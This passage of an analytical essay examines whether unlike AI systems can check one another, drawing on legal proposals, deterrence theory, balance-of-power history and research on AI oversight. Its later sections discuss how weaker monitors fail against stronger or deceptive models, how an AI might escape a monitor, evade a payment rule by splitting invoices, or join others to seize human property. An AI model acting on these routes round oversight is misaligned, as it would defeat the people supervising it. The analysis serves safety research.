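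Arbel and colleagues would avoid these puzzles with a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, owned by identifiable humans and run by AI systems. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. An AI system could act for it only by presenting a digital credential, and a system with full authority could grant others narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100. A victim would sue the A-corp without needing to establish which copy of which model had acted. David Brin's hope that AIs will hold one another to account likewise depends on being able to tell them apart.

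The paper predicts that A-corps will sort AI systems into coherent groups without anyone having to inspect the systems' goals. The systems in charge of an A-corp would have good reason to share control only with others that share their goals, since anyone else might spend the money on different projects. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money, and the survivors would behave like single agents with assets to protect. Those that profited from trade would also have reason to help stop any AI system that threatened the legal order, which would be a form of mutual restraint.

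The weak point is that an A-corp can have something to lose while the AI systems running it do not. Its human owner could withdraw all the money, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge. The systems might also run their riskiest business through an A-corp with almost no assets and keep the profits in another, much as Anna gives her savings to Betty. On withdrawals, Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners of successful A-corps might pay the systems a kind of salary by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals. They also argue that registration and funding requirements would make nearly empty A-corps expensive, and that courts could pursue the owners of an underfunded one.

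Pursuing the owners would deter the owners, though, and they can't supervise everything their AI systems do, which was the case for thick identification. A funding requirement looks more useful. If an A-corp could gain 10 from a wrong and had a 0.3 chance of being punished, it would have to hold assets worth more than 33 to the systems that run it. Regulators would have to estimate that gain in advance, which would be hard to do for a general-purpose system.

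### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

States could use the vulnerability of AI projects to restrain one another. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if one state seemed close to building AI that would let it dominate the rest, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by hacking and, if necessary, by physically attacking its data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back.

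The fear behind such an attack need not be well founded. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that it is far from clear that AI could give one country lasting dominance. A government might still take extreme risks if it believed that American AI threatened its country's survival. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

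Sabotage both denies a state its gain and imposes a loss, so the condition for deterrence is the same as when the firm can reverse a payment. Suppose a state would gain 100 from dominance and lose 50 if its project were destroyed. The threat of sabotage deters the state only if sabotage would succeed more than two thirds of the time.

One objection is that rivals' projects are not equally exposed. If one state keeps its computers in a few large, well-known sites, sabotage might succeed 80% of the time. The state's expected loss is 40 and its expected gain is 20, so it holds back. If its rival has scattered its computers or put them underground, sabotage might succeed only 40% of the time. The rival's expected loss is 20 and its expected gain is 60, so it goes ahead. The threat restrains only the exposed state, and both have reason to make their projects harder to reach. A state with no advanced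 project has no data centres to lose in return, so it may be the most willing to attack someone else's.

A defender of the proposal can reply that deterrence does not require both sides to risk the same losses. A state that cannot reach its rival's computers might threaten the rival's trade or electricity supply, and a state without an AI project still has plenty of other things to lose. This reply is fair, but relying on these other threats makes the arrangement more dangerous, because threatening a country's electricity supply is closer to threatening war, and the other side may doubt that anyone would carry out the threat.

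The leading state could instead try to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could credibly promise not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival. One way would be to arrange a heavy penalty for breaking the promise, but the penalty would have to exceed what even an aggressive American government could gain by breaking it. Otherwise such a government could make the promise, wait until it was dominant and then break it. A promise that rivals only partly believe might still be enough to prevent an attack, because they may doubt that dominance is possible, that the United States is about to achieve it, or that it would use its dominance against them.

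A penalty large enough to deter an AI system today may not deter it later. Patell and Guest note that if AI brings enormous economic growth, sums that seem huge now could come to seem trivial. An AI system's property could likewise come to matter less to it. Computing access that the system values at 40 while it rents its computers might be worth only 5 to it once it owns enough of its own, and a penalty that used to deter it would stop working even though the law had not changed.

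## Order among unlike actors in international relations

States have spent thousands of years restraining one another without a common government, so their history is the longest record of how such restraint works and fails. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning only that no higher authority enforces rules on states. They disagree about whether order under anarchy requires the parties to be alike. They also disagree about whether likeness or order comes first, since competition might itself make the parties alike.

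### Like units

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that states under anarchy become "like units". A tiny state and a superpower both raise taxes, make laws, keep order and arrange their own defence, because neither can rely on anyone else to do it. They differ in power. Inside a country, a court and an army can specialise because a government backs both. The firm in the payments case can likewise divide its work among three AI systems because the bank and the finance director enforce the division. If nobody enforced it, each system would have to secure its own money, computing power and protection, and on Waltz's theory the three would grow alike in function.

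Waltz thought that a balance of power tends to form wherever states want to survive and have no government to protect them, even if they do not share values or want a balance. A state that fears a rising power can look for allies, which Waltz called external balancing, or strengthen itself, which he called internal balancing. Internal balancing often means copying the leader's weapons and institutions, and states that fail to copy what works risk conquest. In this theory, likeness in function is therefore mostly a result of competition. Very different parties could start checking one another and come to resemble one another later.

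The French thinker Raymond Aron gave differences between states more weight. Aron's *Peace and War* (1962) distinguishes homogeneous systems, in which states are of the same type and share a conception of politics, from heterogeneous ones, in which states follow different principles and appeal to contradictory values. Aron considered heterogeneous systems less stable. An eighteenth-century king who lost a war usually lost a province, and the king who beat him had no interest in encouraging subjects to overthrow monarchs. But when revolutionary France offered help in 1792 to all peoples who wanted to recover their liberty, other rulers had to fear losing their thrones as well as territory. Each side in such a conflict has more to lose and can hope for supporters inside the other's country, which makes compromise harder.

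Aron's argument depends on likeness in cognition and likeness in values. Rulers who think about politics in similar ways can predict one another, and rulers who believe in the same kind of regime don't try to abolish each other's. The part about values is weaker than it looks, because different values create this threat only when at least one party wants to impose its own. A purchasing system that cares about low prices and an accounts system that cares about accurate records have different values, but neither threatens the other's existence. The kings fought constantly despite their likeness, and Aron's argument explains only why they usually fought for limited aims.

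### The Indian Ocean, 1500 to 1750

The Indian Ocean after 1500 suggests that order does not require similar parties. Very different powers coexisted there for about 250 years, though often violently. The Mughal Empire came to rule most of India, and the Ottoman Empire reached the Red Sea and the Persian Gulf. The Portuguese crown ran a chain of forts and fleets called the Estado da India. From the early seventeenth century, the Dutch and English East India Companies joined them. These were businesses with shareholders, but their charters let them wage war and sign treaties.

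Phillips and Sharman (2015), in their book chapter *Reconfiguring diversity in the age of empire, 1750–1900*, attribute this order among unlike actors to three conditions. First, the parties had different but compatible aims. The Europeans mainly wanted trade by sea, while the Mughals mainly wanted land and the taxes it yielded. Second, both sides were used to divided authority, in which several rulers hold different rights over the same place. A company could run a trading post as the emperor's humble petitioner while also answering to a king in Europe, and nobody had to settle which of the two was sovereign. Third, Europeans and local rulers improvised, adapting to one another's practices port by port.

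None of these conditions is that the parties share values, and the first nearly requires that they differ. Two parties that want the same province have a reason to fight that a land empire and a trading company lack. But if the parties wanted different things, they may have left each other alone without either restraining the other, so the case may not be evidence that unlike parties can check each other.

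The English company and the Mughals sometimes restrained each other, though they were vulnerable in different ways. The company went to war with the Mughals in 1686, and by 1690 it had to beg the emperor's pardon and pay a large fine, because its trading posts stood on land that his armies could reach. In 1695 an English pirate plundered a Mughal ship returning with pilgrims from Mecca. The company had not sent him, but Mughal officials confined its staff at Surat, its main port in western India, and the company ended up helping to protect Mughal shipping. The Mughals had little chance against English ships at sea and the company had none against Mughal armies on land, but each side had valuable things within the other's reach.

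Away from these points of contact, the order was less impressive. E-International Relations' *Review* of Phillips and Sharman's book points out that the Portuguese, the Dutch and the English dominated the sea in succession while the Mughals dominated much of the land, and counts these as repeated failures of balancing. According to a history that the review quotes, no Indian fleet met the Portuguese in a formal naval engagement again after they won a battle at Diu in 1509. Local merchants often had to buy Portuguese passes to sail waters that their families had sailed for generations. The order looks less like a balance than like two near-monopolies, each able to hurt the other where they met. The lack of conflict probably did more to preserve it than restraint did.

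The security of such an order depends on what kept the parties apart. *The puzzle of durable diversity in International Relations* (2015), the first chapter of the same book, lists several rival explanations for the survival of unlike parties, including the difficulty of projecting power over distance. Phillips and Sharman prefer to explain the difference between land and sea powers by what each had learned to value. The reviewer replies that geography may have shaped those values. Better ships might have changed little if habit kept the Mughals off the sea, but if distance did, the peace would last only until someone could cross it easily.

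The reviewer also doubts that the parties were so unlike. For Waltz, units are alike if they do the same things, however different they look. The Dutch company came for profit and ended up waging war, conducting diplomacy and governing people in Java, so by that standard it became more like a state. This is a fair point about function, but the parties still differed in what they stood to lose. A company that governs Java can still go bankrupt, as the Dutch one eventually did, and its shareholders can lose patience in ways that an emperor's subjects can't.

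### How the order ended

By 1849 the English East India Company had conquered more than 150 million people on the Indian subcontinent, although Phillips and Sharman say it had no decisive technological advantage over its local rivals. Two changes help explain the conquest. The Mughal Empire had broken into competing states after 1707, so no single land power could punish the company as the emperor had done in 1690. In 1765 the company also gained the right to collect the land taxes of Bengal, one of India's richest provinces. Compatible aims had protected the company and Indian rulers from each other, but the company now wanted what those rulers wanted and had the money to pay for an army to take more of it.

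Phillips and Sharman stress that the variety persisted. British rule took in the existing arrangements, and many Indian princes kept their courts and titles under British supremacy. India in 1850 still had many kinds of ruler but very little that could check the company, so counting the kinds of ruler would have been a misleading way to judge the limits on its power. Counting the different AI models in use could mislead in the same way.

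Why do some empires leave other rulers in place while others replace them? Butcher and Griffiths (2020), in *War, interaction capacity, and the structures of state systems*, offer a simple model. An empire can demand tribute, which is cheap to arrange but easy to cheat on, or it can send its own officials to collect taxes, which is reliable but has a high fixed cost. If *D* is what a territory yields, *t* the share that the empire can demand, *m* the fraction of the tribute that actually arrives and *d* the cost of direct rule, direct rule pays more when

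*d* < (1 − *m*) × *t* × *D*

The share *t* equals the empire's chance of winning a war, since both sides bargain with that prospect in mind. Suppose the territory yields 100, the empire would win 60% of the time, and 70% of the tribute arrives. Tribute then brings in 42, while direct rule brings in 60 minus its cost. The empire therefore replaces the local ruler if direct rule costs less than 18 and leaves him in charge if it costs more.

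Better roads and communications make direct rule easier. Butcher and Griffiths compare the Oyo Empire in West Africa, where travel and communication were difficult, with Mysore in southern India, where they were easier. Both faced growing competition from rivals around 1800. Oyo kept collecting tribute, while Mysore replaced the middlemen who gathered its taxes with agents who answered directly to the capital. Two cases can't establish the model, but they suggest that weaker parties who could not resist sometimes keep their independence because taking it away would require too much effort.

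### Deterrence between unlike parties

Nuclear weapons let a weak state restrain a strong one without any allies. French strategists in the 1960s called this deterrence of the strong by the weak. France could not have won a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, but to deter an attack it only had to threaten more damage than conquering France was worth.

Deterrence requires that the chance of punishment times the loss exceed the gain, a condition that very unequal states can meet. Suppose conquest would be worth 50 to the larger state, and the smaller could destroy cities that the larger values at 1,000. Any chance of retaliation above 5% is then enough to deter an attack. The larger state may have a hundred times as many warheads, but they help only if they can destroy the smaller state's weapons before it uses them. If an attack would destroy each weapon with a probability of 0.9, independently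 of the rest, a state with five has a 41% chance that at least one survives, and a state with twenty has an 88% chance. These figures would no longer hold if a spy obtained a list of every site, because all the weapons would then fail together.

Waltz wrote in 2000 that nuclear weapons had decisively changed how some states provide for their security but had not changed the anarchy among states. These weapons also made very unequal states more alike in vulnerability, though not in power, since a rich country and a poor one could each have its capital destroyed within hours. This supports the view that checks and balances require likeness, but it leaves open whether a threat can work when the parties have nothing similar to lose.

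Armed groups test whether deterrence can work between unlike actors. A government can't threaten the capital of a group that has none, and some members of such groups are willing to die. Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva's *Deterring Terrorism* (2006) argues that governments can still deter many of these groups by threatening what they do value, especially their political goals. One example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which fought for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines. Cooperating with al-Qaida's network would have brought American power against it and hurt its chances of self-rule, so it had a reason not to cooperate. The paper also notes that a network includes financiers, suppliers and host governments, many of whom have homes and bank accounts to lose even if the fighters do not.

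Suppose a group would gain 10 from an attack and values self-rule at 100. If the government's threatened response would lower the group's chance of self-rule from 40% to 20%, the expected loss is 20, and the group should hold back. The threat works only because the group already has some chance of success. A government that already does everything it can to defeat the group's cause has nothing left to threaten it with, just as people had no further threat to make against AI systems that expected deletion anyway. So deterring a very different opponent requires leaving it some hope of getting part of what it wants. A government can't do that if the group's goal is to destroy the government.

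The method also requires knowing what the other side wants. Governments can learn a lot about an armed group from its manifestos, defectors and history of negotiation. But they still make mistakes, and a threat against the wrong goal can turn a local movement into an international one.

### How often balancing fails

Most of what scholars believed about balances of power came from modern Europe, where the theory began. Testing the theory on that same history proves little, so a team of nine scholars tested it on other places and periods. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) reports the results. Three of the team also edited *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), a companion book with eight case studies. The cases cover the Near East under Assyria, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome,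 ancient India, China before its first unification, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia between 1300 and 1900.

The theory did badly in these cases. Kaufman and colleagues write that "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance", where hegemony means one state's effective control over the foreign policy of others. Assyria, Rome, the Mauryan Empire in India and the state of Qin in China each overcame rivals that together had once been stronger. The Greek victory over Persia in 480 and 479 BCE is the best-known success for balancing, but only about thirty of the hundreds of Greek cities joined the alliance, and some of the others fought for Persia.

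The companion book's definitions affect this result. The book classes a system as hierarchical once a single state dominates most of it, so Rome counts as dominant even though it never subdued the Parthian Empire to its east. Under a stricter definition, fewer cases would count as failures. But the team was generous to the theory in one way, because it also looked for unsuccessful attempts at balancing. States did make such attempts, often too late or with too few allies.

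Balancing failed for several reasons. A coalition against a rising power protects every state, including those that contribute nothing, so each state is tempted to leave the fighting to others. States also misjudge who the main threat is. Around 200 BCE several Greek states, alarmed by the kings of Macedon and Syria, asked Rome for help. They balanced against the nearer danger by bringing in the power that would eventually rule them. The rising state can also buy off its opponents one at a time. Hui (2005) emphasises this strategy in *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe*, a study of why Europe kept its balance when China lost it. Kaufman and colleagues add that a conqueror can divide a single rival from within by bribing its officials. Qin's rivals together had more than enough strength to stop it at the start, but Qin broke up their alliances and conquered the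 last rival in 221 BCE.

Copying the leader was harder than Waltz's theory suggests. A king who wants a modern army may have to tax his nobles, who may block the reform until it is too late. When a power in the centre of Europe grew too strong, Russia and later the United States entered from the edges. Modern Europe may owe its balance partly to this supply of new great powers, which other systems lacked.

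Even the European record is disputed. The historian Paul Schroeder argued that European states had often hidden from a threat or joined the stronger side. In *Correspondence* (1995), an exchange in *International Security*, his critics attacked his theoretical reasoning but granted that he had shown that, in the aggregate, states do not balance. Nexon's *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009) concludes that at most a "weak" version of balance-of-power theory might survive.

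Motin (2024) studied systems of three great powers, including the Three Kingdoms of third-century China, and found that the two weaker ones usually ally against the strongest. That is encouraging for the example of three AI systems with strengths of 40, 35 and 25. But the Three Kingdoms lasted only about sixty years before the northern state and its successor absorbed the other two. Motin also found that when one of three powers suddenly declines, the other two have a strong incentive to race to seize what is left of it.

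Chan argues in *Looking for Balance* that a dominant state's conduct matters more than its power in provoking others to combine against it. Bismarck's Germany calmed its neighbours, while Napoleon's France alarmed them. If so, a patient power can grow without provoking the coalition that would stop a reckless one. This weakens the coalition condition, which requires that enough of the others would unite. They might unite only after the strongest party has behaved badly, when it may already be too strong to stop.

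Defenders of the theory can answer that dominance does not last. The Babylonians and the Medes joined forces to destroy Assyria, but by then it had terrorised the region for generations. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Waltz expected other great powers to restore a balance against the United States soon, as *Unrest Assured* (2011) recounts. Wohlforth disputed this prediction in 1999. Motin now counts China, Russia and the United States as great powers, so Waltz may have been right that a balance would return but wrong about how soon. However, China's rise fits the theory's mechanism poorly, since much of that rise came from trade with the United States, the country it was supposedly balancing.

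### The partitions of Poland

A balance of power can also hold and still destroy a state. In 1772 Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria feared what it would gain. Frederick II of Prussia favoured letting Russia take part of Poland instead, with Prussia and Austria each taking a part too. Poland was not involved in the dispute, but it lost almost a third of its territory. Austria's ruler, Maria Theresa, had moral objections but took her share because refusing would have left Austria weaker than the others. Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and in 1795 all three divided what was left.

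Diplomats called this principle compensation. According to Kaufman and colleagues, great powers can keep their relative positions if each gains when the others do. Suppose three powers have a strength of 30 each and a fourth has 12. If the three divide the fourth equally, each has 34, and any two of them still outweigh the third by 68 to 34. The coalition condition, which prevents one party from overpowering all the rest, holds both before and after the partition, but it does not protect a single party from the combined strength of the others.

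Poland was partitioned despite its similarities to the three powers that divided it, and its differences from them may have contributed. Those powers were hereditary monarchies with strong central governments. Poland elected its kings, and any member of its parliament could veto a law and end the session. The veto gave each member a check on the rest, but it also let foreign governments block a reform by bribing one deputy. Poland abolished the veto in its constitution of 1791. Russia invaded the next year, and Empress Catherine II justified the partition that followed partly as a defence against revolutionary ideas from France, which is close to what Aron feared from differences in values.

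Poland might have survived if it could have hurt any of its neighbours badly enough to deter them. It had no weapon like France's later nuclear force and no ally willing to fight for it. Britain and France might have objected for the sake of the European balance of power, but they did not go to war over a partition that left the three eastern powers about as equal as before.

### What carries over to artificial agents

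These historical cases give good reason to reject the claim that restraint always requires likeness in values, function or power. The Mughals restrained a trading company, and France could deter a superpower, because in each case the weaker or different party could threaten something the other did not want to lose. For AI systems, the example of armed groups is probably the most useful. A system that loses little by being deleted may still care a great deal about whether its goal succeeds. If a purchasing system wants a particular supplier to prosper, the firm using the system can threaten to drop that supplier. But the firm must first know the system's goal, and AI systems have no defectors or history of negotiation from which to learn it. A system may also tell people whatever serves its goal.

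The point about compatible aims also applies to AI systems. Two systems that need different things, such as one that manages a warehouse and one that translates contracts, have few reasons to fight. But highly capable systems with almost any goal could use more computing power and electricity, so as they grow they may come to seek the same resources, as happened in Bengal when the company discovered land taxes.

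The separation of land from sea has no natural counterpart in software. A firm can use access permissions to keep the purchasing system away from the bank's controls, but that separation lasts only while somebody maintains it and no system finds a way around it. Taking over another party may also be much easier for AI systems. An empire needed roads, garrisons and tax collectors to rule a province directly, whereas an AI system that broke into a rival's servers might run copies of itself there within minutes. In Butcher and Griffiths's model, that would mean a very low *d*, which removes one reason strong parties have had for leaving weak ones alone.

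Speed could help or harm a balance of power among AI systems. AI developers can copy one another's methods in months and have no nobles to obstruct reform, so internal balancing may work better among them than it did among Qin's rivals. New developers might also enter from the edges, as Russia and the United States did in Europe, if they can get enough chips. But speed could make coalitions harder to form. The alliance that destroyed Assyria formed after generations of Assyrian dominance, whereas those threatened by an AI system that can prepare an attack in days would have to agree on the danger and a response before the attack was ready.

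People could be in the position Poland was in when its neighbors partitioned it. If several AI systems balanced one another and were all much stronger than people, they could divide up what people own without upsetting the balance, and each would have a reason to take its share before the others did.

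## Similar cognition

The Mughals could punish the English company without knowing how its shareholders in London thought, because its trading posts stood in plain view. Much of what an AI system does is harder to see and judge, so a checker may need a mind like the one it checks. That could mean thinking in the same way, as a copy of the purchasing system would, or being equally capable, as a rival developer's best model might be even if it thinks very differently.

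The accounts system can check the purchasing system by *understanding* how it arrives at its choices, *predicting* what it will do next, or *verifying* whether an output, such as a particular invoice, is correct. A checker often has one of these abilities without the others. Office workers can predict that a colleague will be late without understanding why, and a teacher can mark a sum without knowing how the pupil did it.

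### Understanding and predicting another system

Likeness seems to help most with understanding. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what patterns of activity inside a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, represent, such as city names. On a kind of pattern that was not in the training, the small model scored about 50 out of 100 at explaining itself, a model of the same size from another developer scored 21, and a related model nearly nine times as large scored 13. The larger model's score rose to 34 when the researchers first gave it a rough translation between its own internal activity and the small model's. So part of the advantage of likeness is that the explainer needs no translation.

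Reading a model's internals has been less useful for predicting what the model will do. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) gave an AI agent tools for doing this and asked it whether particular changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The agent did no better with the tools than by reading the conversation alone, although similar tools had helped in earlier studies of models trained to hide a habit.

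Trial and error worked better. Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts when two of the code's parameters were named "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors to one in 30. A checker very unlike Gemma could have discovered this by running the same experiment.

A record of past behaviour also helps, and an outsider can use it at least as well as the system itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well various methods predict when models will misbehave, for instance by giving in to pressure or breaking a policy. It scored the methods by correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. Models that saw their own records scored 0.19, and another model that saw the same records scored 0.28. The best method used only the average behaviour of other models and scored 0.53. This works because models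 tend to misbehave in the same situations, but it can fail where they differ more. On one test of whether agents keep to a policy, it scored −0.09.

Other studies suggest that likeness helps. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own answers did better than other models trained to predict those answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's own explanations helped an observer predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models did, even stronger models. Song and colleagues, whose work *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses, attribute such advantages to similarity, since a model is more like itself than like any other. Likeness may therefore help a checker predict particular answers. It is less reliable for predicting misconduct, partly because models understate their own. Blandfort and Pawar found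 that models' estimates of harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

For mutual restraint, the checked party must also be able to predict the checker, which is easier when the checker is very simple. If the accounts system refuses every invoice above $10,000 that lacks a second signature, the purchasing system can predict the refusal from the rule alone, without modeling how the accounts system reasons. This predictability deters the misconduct the rule covers, but it also lets a clever system evade the rule, for example by splitting an $18,000 purchase into two $9,000 invoices.

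### Cognitive comparability

The political theorist Tony Rost makes the most developed argument that accountable government depends on similar minds. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough parity of cognitive architecture between those who govern and those they govern. Nobody had to state the assumption, because every government so far has consisted of people.

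Rost tests it by imagining a system far more capable than any human institution. The system has authority over a limited field, such as checking compliance with treaties, and at least tries to do its job. He then considers six conditions that people normally expect an unelected body, such as a central bank, to meet.

| Condition | What it requires of people | Rost's verdict on the imagined system |
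|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | They can assess the reasons for its decisions | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Accountability | They can make it explain itself and impose penalties | Failure that technical progress might remove |
| Corrigibility | They can correct it or shut it down | Failure that technical progress might remove |
| Non-domination | They can effectively contest what it does | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
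| Subsidiarity | They can confine it to what lower levels of government cannot do | Structural failure that better design might remove |
| Resilience | They can cope if it breaks down | Structural failure that better design might remove |

Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap in ability itself and gets worse as the gap widens. For example, subsidiarity fails because people have a reason to keep handing tasks to a system that does everything better.

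Rost also argues that three of these conditions, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination, all depend on people's ability to evaluate the system, so they fail together when people can't do so. A central bank may say little about its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governor, their economists can judge the answers, and politicians can appoint somebody else if the answers are bad. A weakness in one check leaves the others intact. But if nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, legislators don't know whether to accept the bank's reasons, when to penalise it or which decisions to contest.

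Rost's case has only one superior system, and he acknowledges that several systems checking one another would change the analysis, particularly for resilience and non-domination. Resilience is the clearest gain, since another system could take over if one broke down. Accountability might also partly recover, because a second system of similar ability could judge the first one's explanations and tell people when to impose a penalty.

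Legitimacy would be harder to restore, because people still couldn't follow the reasons. They would also have to decide whether to believe the second system, as a patient who can't judge a diagnosis has to decide whether to trust a second doctor. If the doctors disagree, the patient at least learns that something may be wrong, but if they agree, the patient can't tell whether both are right, mistaken or protecting the hospital. So AI checkers may make the problem of comparability easier for people to handle, but they don't remove it.

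Rost defines comparability as similarity in how minds work, but most of his argument requires only that people can evaluate what the system does. The two requirements would be the same if evaluating an output always required a mind like the one that produced it.

### A proof checker that is nothing like a mathematician

Mathematics provides a clear case in which a checker does not need to think like the system it checks. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write proofs that a computer can check. A fairly small program at its core confirms that fixed rules allow each step. This program has no learned knowledge of mathematics, cannot hold a conversation and could not find an interesting proof by itself. By any ordinary standard, it is less like a language model than a person is.

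In 2026 Lean verified proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI found in September that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, and Lean checked the result. According to *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026), OpenAI released hundreds more results in October, including a Lean-checked proof of the unique games conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science.

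Later that month an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any set of *n* yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three of the choices. As *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) explains, the hypothesis held that for some fixed number *c* above zero, every method of solving 3-SAT needs time of at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup>. OpenAI's system found a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*. The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper does, but that bound still refutes the hypothesis.

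3-SAT shows why a simple checker can judge a much cleverer solver. With 100 choices there are about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, but anyone can check a proposed combination by reading once through the list. The new method does not close this gap in practice, because Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it still tries every combination on any puzzle small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

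Finding a proof differs from checking one in much the same way. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) notes that if every problem with quickly checkable answers were also quick to solve, a computer could efficiently find any reasonably short formal proof. Nobody knows whether all such problems are quick to solve. OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received for the October release, while Lean only had to check what the system produced.

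Checking doesn't require understanding either. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a difficult proof as a student in 1985, until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, Fortnow "had nothing".

People still have to read the statement that Lean checks. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, points out that the main worry is a mistake in translating a theorem into Lean's language, rather than a bug in Lean itself. After such a mistake, Lean would verify something other than what people intended. Szeider read the Lean statement of the refutation and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound. That took expertise, but much less than finding the proof. The arrangement has three unlike parties: an AI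 system that finds the proof, a simple program that checks the steps, and a person who checks that the formal statement expresses the intended result.

This is enough to reject the claim that a checker must think like the system it checks, or think as well as that system does. It also shows that evaluating a superior system can require much less than Rost's argument suggests, at least when people only need to know whether an output is correct. It does less to establish legitimacy in Rost's sense, because citizens who learned that a new tax followed correctly from certain premises might still want to know why anyone should accept those premises.

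### Why most conduct has no proof

Lean's success depends on an exact statement of what would count as correct and on steps that are easy to check. It also helps that Lean can reject anything it can't confirm, since a mathematician can repair a failed proof later and the delay does little harm.

Some of the firm's payment rules meet these conditions. However clever the purchasing system becomes, a simple program can still confirm that an invoice matches the order, that the bank details match those on file and that a delivery record exists. But the firm's aim is to pay only for goods that real suppliers have delivered. The program checks only records, not the warehouses or companies they describe, so it would accept a forged delivery record.

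Other aims are harder to state, because nobody has an exact definition of treating suppliers fairly or not misleading the board. Even in mathematics, formal statements can take a surprising amount of work. *Complexity and Lean* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a computer can carry out a few elementary operations quickly. The claim is so obvious that Fortnow did not mention it when explaining the proof that uses it, but it is very complicated to formalise.

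Refusing anything that lacks a proof also creates more work in a business. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 payments a month and 95% arrive with complete evidence. Someone must review the 50 payments the program refuses by hand, which is probably manageable. If only 60% have complete evidence, that number rises to 400, and the firm will soon be tempted to relax the rule.

One response is to make more conduct checkable, as a proof is. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that people approve a list of the decisions and requirements that a program must satisfy, instead of judging every change a superior system makes to it. The list would be much shorter and more stable than the changes, and machines would check each change against it. Something similar could work for payments. However, the proposal protects people only against harms that the list's writers thought to include, and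 a much cleverer system may find others.

### Oversight across a gap in ability

Where no proof is available, a checker must rely on judgement, and its own ability matters more. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how much this ability matters by having language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. In Mafia, a group looks for a hidden enemy among its members. In Debate, a judge decides which of two opposed debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a deliberate flaw in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to keep an AI system from escaping in a simulated story.

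The researchers scored players with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the checker's rating is *C* and its opponent's is *A*, the checker's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*A* − *C*)/400</sup>)

A checker has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with the same rating, and about a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. But general ability helps more in some games than in others, so the researchers also used a rating of general ability, taken from a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then estimated how often a checker would succeed against an opponent 400 points above it on that rating.

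| Game | Estimated success of the weaker checker |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games only because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. So in all four games, a gap this large leaves the checker with little ability to detect wrongdoing, and the rates generally fall further as the gap widens.

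These figures are rough because they come from lines fitted to the results of models that are now well out of date, and because the researchers told the models to act deceptively instead of studying models that did so without being told to. A single gap also hides differences between the games. In Debate, cleverer judges did better, but cleverer debaters were no more persuasive. In Backdoor Code, cleverer attackers won more often, mainly because more of their flaws worked. Reviewers were about as likely to catch a working flaw whoever had written it. A checker's chances therefore depend on whether extra ability helps more with hiding wrongdoing or with finding it.

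The estimates also assume that people can cross a large gap in ability in smaller steps. A trusted system checks one slightly stronger than itself, which then checks a stronger one. Only neighbouring systems need to be close in ability, so the two ends of the chain can be very unequal. But every step has to succeed, so a chain of four steps that each work 90% of the time works only 66% of the time. A single system that deceives its checker can then approve everything above it.

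Later experiments suggest that a weak judge does better with help from another strong system, under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a weak model judge a stronger model's answers to coding and logic problems. The judge heard either from the answering model alone or from a critic as well. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the example of Lean. A strong critic can turn a question the judge could not answer into a claim the judge can check,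 such as that a program fails on a particular input.

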